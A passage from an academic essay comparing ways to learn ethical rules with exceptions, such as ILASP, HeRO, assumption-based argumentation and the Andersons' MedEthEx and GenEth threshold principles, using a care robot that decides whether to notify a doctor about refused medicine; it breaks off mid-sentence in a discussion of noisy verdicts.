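In `[1@3]`, the 1 is the penalty and the 3 is the priority level. The solver minimises the total penalty at the highest level first and uses lower levels only to break ties. In case 3, notifying has a penalty at level 3 and waiting has one at level 2, so the solver selects waiting. The last line makes waiting the fallback. Case 4 again requires an exception, so the level-3 constraint must become `:~ notify, advance_refusal, not pressured. [1@3]`.

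ILASP learns such constraints from pairs of examples ranked by preference, such as "in case 3, waiting is better than notifying". *User Preference Learning*, a page on ILASP's website, explains how to obtain these pairs from behaviour. For example, a traveller who picks one journey out of four supplies three pairs, each ranking the chosen journey above one of the others. Each pair can have its own context, so ILASP can learn that avoiding a long walk becomes the top priority when it rains.

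The page's applications are schedules, cars, journeys and sushi, where it is reasonable to assume that people usually choose what they prefer. That assumption is riskier in ethics, since a tired carer may do something she would not defend the next day, so the pairs should come from verdicts rather than records of what the staff did.

Priority levels are also strict, so any difference at a higher level outweighs all differences at lower levels. Law and colleagues give an example with walking distance at level 2 and cost at level 1, where a journey with slightly less walking is preferable however much more it costs. Likewise, in the medicine program, no amount of harm at level 2 could outweigh a refusal at level 3. Penalties at the same level are added together, so a programmer who wants a trade-off has to put both considerations on one level and choose a numerical weight for each.

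### Learning ranked rules

In legal applications, researchers have learned the rules and their ranking together. Johnston and Governatori (2003), in *Induction of Defeasible Logic Theories in the Legal Domain*, use defeasible logic, which Donald Nute invented. It has ranked rules like those at the start of this section, and also "defeaters", which can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. Their illustration, from weakest to strongest, is a small theory of criminal law:

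```
             ⇒ -guilty
evidence     ⇒ guilty
-motive      ~> -guilty
alibi        ⇒ -guilty
```

The line with `~>` is a defeater. If there is evidence and an alibi, the accused is innocent. If there is evidence but no motive, the defeater blocks the conclusion of guilt without establishing innocence, so neither verdict follows.

A defeater is the wrong tool for the pressure in case 4 because it blocks a conclusion rather than disabling a rule, as an undercutter does. If `pressured ~> notify` were ranked highest, the robot could no longer conclude that it should not notify. But it could not conclude that it should notify either, because the refusal rule would still apply and outrank the harm rule.

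Finding the smallest theory that fits a set of cases is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists. Johnston and Governatori's learner, HeRO, therefore adds one rule at a time. For each position in the ranking, it searches for the rule that most increases the number of cases the theory gets right. It stops when no single rule increases that number.

The medicine cases show a weakness of this method. HeRO would begin with `⇒ -notify`, which is right in three cases. The best additions then raise the total to four. One of them is the harm rule, which corrects cases 1 and 4 but gets case 3 wrong. Adding the refusal rule above it would correct case 3 but get case 4 wrong, leaving the total unchanged, so HeRO would stop. A theory with two more rules fits all five cases, but neither rule improves the total without the other. If the records also stated explicitly when there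 was no pressure, HeRO could fit all five cases by adding `advance_refusal, -pressured ⇒ -notify`.

On larger datasets it did well. One consisted of 2,400 invented applications for a benefit paid to pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. HeRO learned this theory, again from weakest to strongest:

```
                            ⇒ grant
distance_short, inpatient   ⇒ -grant
-spouse                     ⇒ -grant
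absent                      ⇒ -grant
age_under_60                ⇒ -grant
capital_over_limit          ⇒ -grant
```

HeRO's theory was right in 99.8% of cases, compared with 98.75% to 99.25% for neural networks Bench-Capon had trained on the same kind of data. It is also much easier to check than the networks are. A reader who knows the regulations can see that the theory omits the requirement to have paid contributions in four of the last five years, and that it lets men qualify at 60 instead of 65. On a second dataset, designed to test each condition separately, HeRO's accuracy fell to 82%, and the neural networks' was 77%.

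With a slightly different setting, HeRO chose the more cautious rule when two were equally good. It then learned a theory that begins with `⇒ -grant`, which denies the benefit by default, and grants it only if the applicant is known to meet the main conditions. This theory was as accurate as the earlier one, but it denies the benefit to an applicant with nothing on record, whereas the earlier one grants it. As with the insulin rule, the cases did not determine what the default should be.

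HeRO also puts all its rules in a single order, even if some of them have never conflicted. If two rules with opposite conclusions later apply together for the first time, the program will resolve the conflict using an order that no judge has considered. In the reason model, by contrast, a priority exists only if a decision implies it.

### Learning what attacks a rule

Assumption-based argumentation does not rank rules. Each rule may depend on assumptions, and every assumption has a contrary. One argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of one of the other's assumptions. *Learning Brave Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks via ASP* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2024) presents a system that learns such frameworks from positive and negative examples.

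It first memorises the facts it needs in order to fit the examples, and then generalises them one by one. From the fact that the robot should notify in case 1, it could form the rule "notify if there is serious harm". This rule wrongly covers case 3, so the system adds an assumption, α, and records case 3 as an instance of its contrary. Generalising that record can give "the contrary of α holds if there is a refusal", which in turn wrongly covers case 4 and needs an assumption β. The result is

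```
notify      ← serious_harm, α
contrary(α) ← advance_refusal, β
contrary(β) ← pressured
```

In ASP, α becomes `not contrary(α)`, which gives the same nested program as before. As with FOLD, the user doesn't have to declare the new predicates. Here pressure attacks the refusal argument itself, which is what the judge meant.

However, the 2024 system is a brave learner, so it needs only one acceptable set of arguments to match the examples. The paper's main example is a version of a classic puzzle about Richard Nixon, in which Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not. Two people, a and b, are both Quakers and Republicans, and nothing else distinguishes them, but the examples label only a as a pacifist. The system can fit both labels by learning that such a person is either a normal Quaker or a normal Republican, without determining which. In one of the acceptable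 sets of arguments, a is then a pacifist and b is not.

That is a fair description of an unresolved conflict, but it does not tell the robot how to act. If two residents had identical records and opposite verdicts, this learner could accept both verdicts, and the robot could treat the next such resident either way. The version in *ABA Learning via ASP* (2023) uses cautious learning, so it could not find a general rule that fits both verdicts.

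De Angelis and colleagues report that their system performs well against ILASP on standard benchmarks. The three researchers have since worked with others on argumentation with constraints in *Constrained Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (De Angelis, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2026). A separate paper, *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025), applies a weighted version of assumption-based argumentation to ethics.

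### When changing the order changes too much

A ranking affects every situation in which both rules apply, including those that nobody had in mind. *Fundamental Revisions on Constraint Hierarchies for Ethical Norms* (Fungwacharakorn, Tsushima and Satoh, 2022) shows this with another case of lying to protect someone. Lying is the only way to protect the person, and protecting people ranks above not lying, but the person may be a criminal, whom one should not protect. One could swap the two norms in the ranking or rewrite the protection norm to exclude lying for criminals.

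| Option | Best under the original ranking? | After the swap? | After the rewrite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie and protect a criminal | yes | no | no |
| Lie and protect someone else | yes | no | yes |
| Tell the truth and protect nobody | no | yes | no |

The swap corrects the verdict about criminals, but it also means giving up everyone else in hiding. The rewrite changes only the wrong verdict, though it takes three edits to the norm's text. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues add that, with re-ranking, an order that gives the intended verdicts is computationally hard to find and may not exist, most obviously if there is only one norm.

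A ranking therefore works well when one rule should always override the other in a conflict, as with rescuing and waiting at the bridge. Both rules stay short, and the lower-ranked one still applies whenever the agent can satisfy both. If the outcome depends on another fact, such as who is in hiding or how the resident came to sign, that fact has to go into a rule or an exception.

The rewrite can be too narrow, however, because the method that Fungwacharakorn and colleagues use removes only one complete description of a situation from the norm. This works well when situations are described by three properties, but with ten it removes only one of up to 1,024 combinations. If one of the ten was whether it was raining, and it was raining in the original case, the revised norm would still recommend lying for a criminal on a dry day.

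## Exceptions compared with raised duty thresholds

Exception clauses and rankings both treat a fact as either present or absent, but harm comes in degrees, so a rule about harm may need a threshold. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson have built three systems that use such thresholds. MedEthEx and GenEth use ILP to learn them from judged cases, and EthEl applies those learned by MedEthEx. When a new verdict contradicts a rule, the learner changes the rule's thresholds or adds another rule with its own thresholds, but never adds an exception.

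### Scoring duties in MedEthEx

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, which advises health workers when a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment. The worker can either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal as final. The three relevant duties are to avoid harm, provide a benefit and respect the patient's autonomy. They come from a standard textbook of biomedical ethics by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress.

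An ethicist scores both actions on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. A score of −2 for avoiding harm, for example, means that the action will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented. MedEthEx learned from four cases:

- A patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. Accept.
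- A patient with a virus refuses a drug that would slightly relieve his symptoms, because he has heard untrue rumours about it. Accept.
- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. Try again.
- A patient refuses simple surgery to remove a large growth from his face, and his doctor thinks the refusal comes from depression. Try again.

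In this table, the scores are in the order harm, benefit, autonomy:

| Treatment | Try again | Accept | Verdict | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| Drug for symptoms | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| Chemotherapy | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| Facial surgery | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | try again | 0, +4, −2 |

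A duty differential is how much better one action satisfies a duty than another action does. The last column shows the right action's scores minus the wrong action's. Swapping the two actions reverses the signs and gives a negative example, which the learned principle must not cover.

This is the complete principle that MedEthEx learned, with letters added to the clauses:

```
A:  harm ≥ −4  and  benefit ≥ −4  and  autonomy ≥ 3
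or
B:  harm ≥ −1  and  benefit ≥ −3  and  autonomy ≥ −1
or
C:  harm ≥ 1   and  benefit ≥ −4  and  autonomy ≥ −2
or
D:  harm ≥ −4  and  benefit ≥ 3   and  autonomy ≥ −2
```

Each line is a threshold clause. One action is preferable to another if its differentials meet every lower bound in at least one clause. "Harm" is the differential for avoiding harm, so a positive number means that the action prevents more harm than the alternative. A differential can't go below −4, so a bound of −4 imposes no condition.

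In Anderson and colleagues' English translation of the principle, the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve some harm or a severe loss of benefit.

The dilemma has 18 possible cases, because there are three levels of harm, three levels of benefit, and a refusal that either is or isn't fully autonomous. Under clause A, the worker should accept the refusal in the nine cases where it is fully autonomous. In the other nine, the worker should try again if there is any harm (six cases, clause C) or if there is no harm but a large benefit (one case, clause D), and should accept the refusal in the remaining two (clause B). Four verdicts were therefore enough to settle the other 14 cases, though partly because the dilemma is so narrow.

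Clause B makes less sense outside these 18 cases. All its bounds are negative, so an action can count as preferable even if it is slightly worse on every duty. If two actions have identical scores, the clause makes each preferable to the other. Anderson and colleagues call the clause's reach "somewhat speculative" and expect later cases to correct it.

The Andersons reused the principle in EthEl, a system that reminds patients to take their medicine. If a patient refuses, EthEl decides whether to notify an overseer, usually a doctor. Notifying takes the place of trying again. The overseer enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours the harm would take, and does the same for the lost benefit. EthEl adjusts the scores as time passes and notifies the overseer once they satisfy the principle.

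Suppose the harm rises evenly from 0 to 2 over four hours, and fractions are allowed. After one hour, notifying scores +0.5 for avoiding harm and not notifying scores −0.5. The differential is 1, so clause C applies if the autonomy differential is −2. For a medicine whose maximum harm is 1, EthEl would wait two hours before notifying. A rule with a single fact such as `serious_harm` would need a separate way to determine when that fact becomes true.

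In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) applied this approach, using principles learned from cases to control both a simulated robot and a real one.

### Raising bounds and adding clauses in GenEth

MedEthEx starts with a fixed list of duties and a fixed scale. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, present a more general system that builds both in a dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist enters a case, names its ethically relevant features and says to what degree each is present. GenEth then infers a duty to maximise or minimise each feature. Its definition of a principle is

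p(a₁, a₂) holds if there is a clause j such that Δdᵢ ≥ vᵢⱼ for every duty i

where Δdᵢ is the differential of duty i between actions a₁ and a₂, and vᵢⱼ is the lower bound for that duty in clause j.

GenEth starts with a single clause whose bounds are all at their minimum, so that every action is preferable to every other. It raises the bounds until the clause no longer covers any negative case. If this also excludes a positive case, GenEth adds another clause and raises its bounds, until the clauses together cover all the positive cases and none of the negative ones.

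The main example is a car that can take control from its driver. This is how the principle develops over the first four cases:

| Case | Verdict | Principle afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The driver moves into a clear lane because there is an object ahead | do not take control | autonomy ≥ −1 |
| The driver keeps drifting out of the lane for no visible reason | take control | (lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1) or lane ≥ 1 |
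| The driver is speeding to take a passenger to a hospital | do not take control | no change |
| The driver starts to brake for a bale of hay, but sudden braking would cause the vehicle behind to hit the car | take control | lane ≥ 1, or (lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −3), or collision ≥ 1 |

The case of the drifting driver requires both kinds of revision. Taking control is right despite an autonomy differential of −2, which the existing clause excludes, so GenEth adds a new clause, `lane ≥ 1`. It also raises the lane bound in the existing clause to `lane ≥ −1`. Otherwise, that clause would make leaving the driver in control the preferable action, because doing so respects autonomy.

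After two more cases, one about reckless speeding and one about a person in the road, the principle has five clauses, one of which is still `lane ≥ 1` with no condition about harm. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the car would stay in the lane if it took control. The `lane` clause makes taking control preferable, while another clause, `harm ≥ 1`, makes leaving the driver in control preferable. If an ethicist entered this case, GenEth could change the `lane` clause to `lane ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1`, which would remove the conflict without changing any of the six earlier verdicts. The revised clause would also protect drivers who swerve to avoid a cyclist or a falling tree, as long as someone scores the danger. Raising a bound works well here because the revision depends on the amount of harm, which is already one of the scores.

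### Why a threshold cannot make an exception

The care robot that has to decide whether to notify a doctor needs a different kind of revision. In cases 1 and 3 of the medicine example there is serious harm, but the written refusal in case 3 means that the robot should not notify. Suppose that the harm in case 3 is slightly greater. The differentials for notifying, in the order harm, benefit, autonomy, could then be:

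```
case 1:  (+2, +1, −2)   notify
case 3:  (+3, +1, −2)   do not notify
```

No set of threshold clauses fits both verdicts. If a clause with bounds h, b and a covers case 1, then 2 ≥ h, 1 ≥ b and −2 ≥ a. Case 3 differs only in its first differential, which is 3 instead of 2 and so also meets the bound h, so the clause covers case 3 as well.

The argument works for any number of duties. If a clause with bounds vᵢ covers a case with differentials xᵢ, then xᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every duty i. If another case has differentials yᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every duty, then yᵢ ≥ vᵢ, so the clause covers that case too. Adding clauses can't exclude the second case, because the clauses are joined by "or" and a case needs to satisfy only one of them. Excluding case 3 by its harm would require a bound above 3, which would also exclude case 1.

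An advance refusal blocks the default rule `notify :- serious_harm, not advance_refusal` however great the harm is. In a threshold principle, by contrast, higher differentials can never make a preferable action stop being preferable.

GenEth's published method for detecting contradictions would miss the problem because it checks for cases that have the same features to the same degree but opposite verdicts, and cases 1 and 3 differ in harm. A more complete check would flag any negative case whose differentials are all at least as high as those of a positive case.

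Anderson and colleagues call the property behind this proof a "commonsense inference". If an action is right in one case, and in another case it does at least as well on every duty, it should be right there too. That is hard to deny if the scores include everything that matters. If notifying the doctor prevents more harm in case 3, does just as much good and reduces autonomy no further, it can be wrong only because of something outside the scores. The Andersons could reply that the scores for case 3 are incorrect.

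### Moving the exception into the scores

The natural correction is to treat overriding a written refusal as a graver loss of autonomy, which changes case 3 to (+3, +1, −4). A single clause then gives the right verdict in all five medicine cases:

| Case | Situation | Verdict | Differentials | harm ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious harm | notify | +2, +1, −2 | yes |
| 2 | No serious harm | do not notify | 0, +1, −2 | no |
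| 3 | Serious harm, written refusal | do not notify | +3, +1, −4 | no |
| 4 | Serious harm, refusal signed under pressure | notify | +3, +1, −1 | yes |
| 5 | No serious harm, refusal signed under pressure | do not notify | 0, +1, −1 | no |

This is clause C of MedEthEx's principle, unchanged. The full principle needs one adjustment, because clause B also covers notifying in case 5. If B's bound for autonomy goes up from −1 to 0, the principle makes the right action preferable in all five cases and never makes the opposite action preferable.

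The correction also fits how GenEth works. When two cases contradict each other and the ethicist stands by both verdicts, Anderson and Anderson have the ethicist either add a feature that distinguishes the cases or allow a wider range of degrees for an existing feature. Widening the range for autonomy from ±1 to ±2 extends its differentials from ±2 to ±4, which is enough to include the new score.

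But someone still has to decide which refusals deserve −4. Written as ASP rules, the scores in the table come from this policy:

```
autonomy(-4) :- advance_refusal, not pressured.
autonomy(-2) :- not advance_refusal, not pressured.
autonomy(-1) :- pressured.
```

The first line is the exception clause from the nested medicine program, with a number in place of `ab`. The exception is now in the scoring instead of the rule. A person who reads "harm ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2" cannot tell that written refusals matter, or that pressure invalidates them. The learner doesn't learn either point, because it receives the scores as input.

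MedEthEx already works like this. It gives its highest autonomy score to accepting a fully autonomous refusal, which requires that the patient understand the situation and be free of external constraints, such as pressure from other people, and internal ones, such as pain or irrational fears. Failing any of these conditions is a reason to discount a refusal, but none of them appears in the learned principle. They are built into the interface, where the user answers a series of questions about each duty and the program converts the answers into a score. People designed those questions using what ethicists told them.

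GenEth's driving example contains a similar decision. When the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, both actions score −1 for staying in the lane, presumably because the car would have to change lanes too, so the swerve doesn't count against the driver. Human drivers might see this as an exception to the lane rule, but the principle doesn't mention objects.

Anderson and Anderson deliberately limit the principle to the core of an ethical decision and assign matters such as time and probability to other parts of the system. This is a reasonable way to organise a program, since the same principle can then be used in many settings. However, it weakens their claim that the principle can explain what a machine does. GenEth can usefully trace a clause back to the cases it came from, but for case 3 this would lead to the −4 that the ethicist entered and not to the reason for it.

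### Making the refusal a separate feature

GenEth's other remedy, adding a new feature, can make it possible to represent the exception again. Suppose the ethicist leaves the autonomy differential at −2 in every case and adds a duty to comply with written refusals. Notifying the doctor has a differential of −2 for this duty in cases 3, 4 and 5, and 0 in the other two. A clause with the condition `written ≥ −1` now excludes case 3. The proof still holds, but it no longer applies to cases 1 and 3, because case 3 is now worse than case 1 on one duty.

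Pressure is harder to add. A differential compares two actions, so anything that is the same for both cancels out, and the resident was under pressure whatever the robot does next. To keep this fact, the ethicist has to turn it into a duty that one of the actions fulfils, such as a duty to report pressure. If notifying has a differential of +2 for that duty in cases 4 and 5, these clauses fit all five cases:

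```
harm ≥ 1  and  written ≥ −1
or
harm ≥ 1  and  pressure ≥ 1
```

These are the two flat rules that ILASP could learn from the medicine cases, in a different notation, and they share the defect of treating pressure as a reason to call the doctor. Threshold clauses can therefore express an exception if the fact behind it has its own score. They cannot represent one fact cancelling another, except in the scoring.

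### What else a revision changes

A revision usually affects more cases than the one that prompted it. Suppose a resident whose friend has just died refuses a medicine and wants to be left alone. Missing the dose would cause slight harm, and grief makes the refusal less than fully autonomous, so the differentials are (+1, +1, −2). Under the current clause, "harm ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2", the robot should notify the doctor, but the judge says it should not.

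Raising the bound for harm from 1 to 2 corrects this and keeps the five earlier verdicts. But the clause also stops covering every other case with a harm differential of 1. If differentials are whole numbers from −4 to 4, nine values for benefit and seven for autonomy satisfy the clause, so it stops covering 63 combinations in all. The robot will no longer report slight harm to any resident, even one who refused the medicine because she was confused.

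Adding `not bereaved` to the rule changes only the cases where someone has recorded a bereavement. But the exception applies at every level of harm, so the robot will also stay silent when a bereaved resident refuses a medicine that keeps her alive.

ASP can contain numerical comparisons, as in the rule about large countries at the start, so a programmer can combine the two methods:

```
notify :- harm(H), H >= 1, autonomy(A), A >= -2, not ab.
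ab :- bereaved, harm(H), H < 2.
```

This revision affects only bereaved residents facing slight harm. All three revisions fit the judge's verdict but assume different reasons for it. The judge may think slight harm never justifies a call, or the bereavement may have made the difference. A verdict on another resident with the same scores but no bereavement would distinguish between these reasons. A verdict on a bereaved resident in serious danger would test whether the exception needs a limit.

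Threshold clauses have an advantage when a case involves a new degree of harm. None of MedEthEx's training cases combined severe harm with a refusal that was less than fully autonomous. The closest was the chemotherapy case, which involved moderate harm. Clause C still covers severe harm automatically, because a greater differential always satisfies a lower bound. The same property prevents threshold clauses from making exceptions.

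If the cases given to an ASP learner record `slight_harm`, `serious_harm` and `fatal_harm` as unrelated facts, a rule learned from serious harm won't apply to fatal harm unless the background knowledge contains the order. Numerical conditions solve this, and both FOLD-R and FastLAS can learn them. But a learner that may use `H < 3` as well as `H >= 1` could learn from a handful of cases that the robot should call the doctor only if the harm is not too great. MedEthEx and GenEth cannot learn such a rule because they have only lower bounds, which is a valuable restriction when there are only four or six training cases.

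### Reasons that change direction

The restriction also involves the philosophical assumption that doing better on a duty never makes an action worse. A duty can still matter more in some cases than in others, since each clause has its own bounds.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy rejects this for reasons in general. He argues that a consideration that counts in favour of an action in one case can count against it in another, or not count at all. In a common example, the pleasure an act gives somebody normally counts in its favour, but a bully's enjoyment of humiliating a victim seems to make the act worse. Alcaraz and colleagues call such views holist. Atomist views hold that a reason has the same direction and weight in every context.

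The care home could meet this problem too. A resident's refusal is usually a reason to leave her alone. Suppose, however, that she has a psychiatric illness and once told the staff, "If I ever refuse my tablets, call the doctor, because that's how a relapse starts." Now her refusal is a reason to call, and the more firmly she refuses, the stronger that reason becomes. If the autonomy score simply measures how firmly she objects, the robot will do the opposite of what she asked. ASP can state the reversal directly:

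```
-notify :- refuses, not relapse_plan.
notify  :- refuses, relapse_plan.
```

The Andersons could again change the scoring, so that respecting her autonomy means following the earlier request. This seems right, and Ross would probably have described the case the same way. The duty to respect autonomy still counts in the same direction, but her refusal changes what the duty requires. Dancy's claim is therefore a problem for a system that scores raw facts. It is less of a problem for a system that scores duties, though somebody must then interpret the facts before learning begins.

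Rules with exceptions don't fully satisfy Dancy either. He doubts that morality depends on principles at all, and a program with exception clauses is still a set of principles. If there is always another circumstance that would turn a reason for an act into a reason against it, no finite list of exceptions is complete. A learner can add only the exceptions it can learn from its cases.

Alcaraz and colleagues take a middle position. In their model, each reason has a default weight that other facts can change. Besides undercutters, the model includes attenuators, which partly reduce the weight, and amplifiers, which increase it. They consider GenEth perhaps the closest earlier approach to their own, but their model represents these influences explicitly, whereas GenEth leaves them to whoever enters the scores. In the medicine example, mild pressure could attenuate the refusal instead of undercutting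 it.

### Whether duties can have grades

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi criticised the Andersons' method in a 2019 paper on learning ethical rules from customer-service cases. They say the Andersons' systems assign weights to the duties for each action, compute a weighted sum and choose the action with the highest total. They find the basis for these weights unclear and doubt that anyone can quantify the importance of a duty on a scale from 2 to −2.

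The description is wrong for MedEthEx, EthEl and GenEth. It fits W.D., an earlier program by the Andersons and Armen that computed a weighted sum of Ross's duties. Dyoub and colleagues explain a few pages earlier that W.D. uses weighted sums, while MedEthEx and EthEl learn which action "supersedes" another. Their conclusion then treats all the systems as if they worked like W.D.

In fact, Anderson and colleagues chose threshold clauses because they thought linear weights could not capture how the duties interact. Their four training cases are enough to prove it. Let n, b and a be the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. The weighted sum of the differentials has to be positive in each case:

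```
antibiotic:          −4n − 4b + 3a > 0
drug for symptoms:        −2b + 2a > 0
chemotherapy:         2n + 2b − 2a > 0
facial surgery:            4b − 2a > 0
```

The drug for symptoms requires a > b, and the surgery requires 2b > a. Together they give 2a > 2b > a, so a must be positive. The chemotherapy requires n + b > a, and the antibiotic requires 3a > 4(n + b). Together they give 3a > 4(n + b) > 4a, so a must be negative. Since a can't be both, no weights satisfy all four conditions.

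The ethical explanation is that in MedEthEx a fully autonomous refusal stands whatever the harm, while a less autonomous one is outweighed fairly easily. The two differ by a single point on the autonomy scale. A weighted sum gives that point a fixed value, which a large enough harm can always outweigh.

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, make the same mistake of assuming that duty scores are added together. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison because this will benefit 10,000 shareholders. To prevent this, they argue, the Andersons' system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001. Threshold clauses make such a score unnecessary. If leaving her free has an autonomy differential of at least 3, clause A makes it the preferable action, however much the shareholders would benefit from her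 imprisonment. Imprisoning her would not satisfy any clause, because they all require an autonomy differential of at least −2.

Hooker and Kim also raise a stronger objection, that the Andersons lack an adequate account of autonomy. They offer one based on "action plans", which combine an action with the agent's reasons for it. You violate someone's autonomy if you interfere with such a plan. Suppose someone intends to cross the road once no cars are coming. Pulling her back from an empty road interferes with her plan, but pulling her out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed doesn't, because she never planned to cross in front of one. The physical act is the same, but whether a car is coming determines whether it violates her autonomy at all. Before anyone can score a violation, they need an account like this to determine whether one has occurred.

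For the medical dilemma, the scores in MedEthEx have a clearer basis than Dyoub and colleagues suggest. They measure how far an action satisfies or violates a duty, not how important the duty is. They are also defined in words, such as severe harm, some harm and no harm, and doctors make distinctions like these all the time. The basis is less clear when one number represents several things. Anderson and colleagues combine the intensity of a violation, its duration and the number of people it affects into a single level, without giving a rule for doing so.

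Grading is also hard to avoid. The fact `serious_harm` in the ASP version of the medicine example is a threshold that someone applied before the learner saw the case. Utilitarian alternatives also depend on amounts. The paper *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a machine may eventually have just one duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare, meaning to produce enough of it rather than the most possible. A machine with that duty has to estimate how much welfare each action would produce.

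Threshold clauses require weaker assumptions about the scores than a weighted sum does. They never convert harm into units of autonomy, so the two scales need no common unit. They do assume that equal steps within a duty are equally important, because a differential of 1 can come from reducing a severe violation to a mild one or from turning a neutral action into a helpful one. This assumption is harmless in MedEthEx's 18 cases, since each differential for harm corresponds to one level of harm, and the same is true of the other duties. It matters more in GenEth's driving example, where taking control before the bale of hay scores −1 for preventing a collision and leaving the driver in control scores −2. The principle treats this improvement exactly like one from 0 to +1.

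Some facts in Dyoub and colleagues' own cases have no obvious degrees. A client either has authorisation to see another client's information or does not, so a score from −2 to +2 would add nothing. Recording harm as yes or no, however, discards information the judge probably used. A program can store both kinds of fact, but grades are reliable only if different people would assign similar ones. The Andersons later compared GenEth's verdicts with those of several ethicists, but neither the MedEthEx paper nor the GenEth paper reports whether different ethicists would give the same case the same scores.

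## Telling an exception from a mistaken verdict

So far, a verdict that contradicted the rule has usually led to a change in the rule, as if every verdict were correct. But suppose the care robot has learned to notify the doctor about serious harm, and someone says "do not notify" in such a case. The resident may have refused the medicine in writing, which would make the case an exception. Or the person who gave the verdict may have clicked the wrong button, may disagree with colleagues about how much risk residents can take, or may want to sabotage the robot. The learner receives only the recorded facts and the verdict, not the reason for it.

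### Paying for cases that don't fit

ILASP lets the programmer attach a penalty to each case, a method set out by Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*. The score of a hypothesis H is

score(H) = |H| + the penalties of all the cases that H gets wrong

where |H| is the number of literals in H. ILASP returns the hypothesis with the lowest score. In the input, the penalty follows the name of the case:

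```
#pos(c1@2,  {notify}, {}, {serious_harm.}).
#pos(c16@2, {}, {notify}, {serious_harm. advance_refusal.}).
```

According to the *Noisy Examples* page of the ILASP manual, a case without a stated penalty has an infinite one, so every hypothesis must fit it. The ILASP examples in earlier sections all worked this way. Law and colleagues point out that with real data, fitting every case may be impossible, or undesirable because the program would then reproduce people's errors.

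Suppose there are ten cases of serious harm with the verdict "notify" and five harmless ones with the verdict "do not notify", each with a penalty of 2. The rule `notify :- serious_harm` fits all fifteen and has a score of 2. The empty hypothesis, under which the robot never calls anyone, has a score of 20. Now a judge says "do not notify" in a case with serious harm and a written refusal. The rule gets this case wrong, so its score rises to 4. If the language bias allows refusals to appear only in a separate exception clause, the alternative is

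```
notify :- serious_harm, not ab.
ab :- advance_refusal.
```

This program fits all sixteen cases, but its five literals give it a score of 5. ILASP therefore keeps the old rule and ignores the judge's verdict. After a second case of the same kind, the old rule's score rises to 6, and ILASP adds the exception.

If the main rule may also contain `not advance_refusal`, the hypothesis `notify :- serious_harm, not advance_refusal` scores only 3, and one case is enough.

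| Contradicting cases | Old rule | Separate exception clause | Condition inside the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

So whether ILASP accepts a single verdict as an exception can depend on how the programmer has allowed exceptions to be written, which has nothing to do with whether the judge was right. In general, an exception that adds c literals must correct cases whose penalties total more than c, and a total of exactly c gives a tie. With a penalty of 4, one refusal would have been enough even with a separate clause.

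The number of cases that agree with the rule does not affect the scores here. A thousand more residents in serious danger who had refused nothing would leave every score in the table unchanged, because all three hypotheses classify them correctly. The learner can therefore keep a rare exception in a large file, provided somebody has recorded the fact it depends on and the new clause causes no errors elsewhere.

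Low penalties can prevent ILASP from learning any rule from a small file. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give an example with two cases and a rule of two literals that fits both. ILASP learns the rule when the penalties are infinite but returns the empty hypothesis when they are 1, because leaving one case unexplained adds less to the score ILASP minimises than the rule does.

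The five medicine cases from earlier sections behave the same way. With penalties of 1, the empty hypothesis gets cases 1 and 4 wrong and scores 2, while `notify :- serious_harm` scores 3, so the robot would never call the doctor. With penalties of 3, ILASP learns the harm rule and ignores the written refusal. The full program of six literals ties with the harm rule at penalties of 4 and wins only at 5 or more. The published ethics tasks are about this small, so a programmer who added penalties to them would have to use fairly high ones.

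### When the recorded facts are the same

If nobody recorded the refusal, the contradicting case looks exactly like the ten ordinary cases of serious harm, and no rule can separate them. ILASP must then get either that case wrong, for a penalty of 2, or the other ten, for a penalty of 20. It learns the rule that fits the ten, even if the judge had a good reason for the different verdict.

Following the majority works well if errors are random and not too common. Law and colleagues trained ILASP3 to recognise Hamiltonian graphs from up to 200 examples, some of them deliberately mislabelled. With 20% of the labels wrong, it still classified well over 90% of new graphs correctly. In a second experiment, it learned preferences between journeys with just under 80% accuracy, even when 40% of the comparisons were wrong.

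They also ran ILASP3 on five tasks that Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette had used to test a neural system, with up to 90% of the labels made wrong. Once more than half were wrong, ILASP3 usually learned the opposite of the intended rule. In the task about "less than", it learned "greater than or equal to". Law and colleagues consider this the correct response, and I agree that it is for a program that has only labels to learn from. But wrong ethical verdicts are often not random. If most of the staff share a prejudice, or a group submits the same malicious verdict, the program will learn their view as the rule and treat the correct verdicts as noise.

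The opposite error is also possible, because a mistaken verdict can turn into an exception. Imagine that someone clicks on "do not notify" by accident in a case of serious harm, and that the language bias includes twenty irrelevant properties, each of which is independently present in one case in twenty. The chance that at least one of them is present in the mistaken case and absent from the ten correct ones is about 46%. ILASP could then learn

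```
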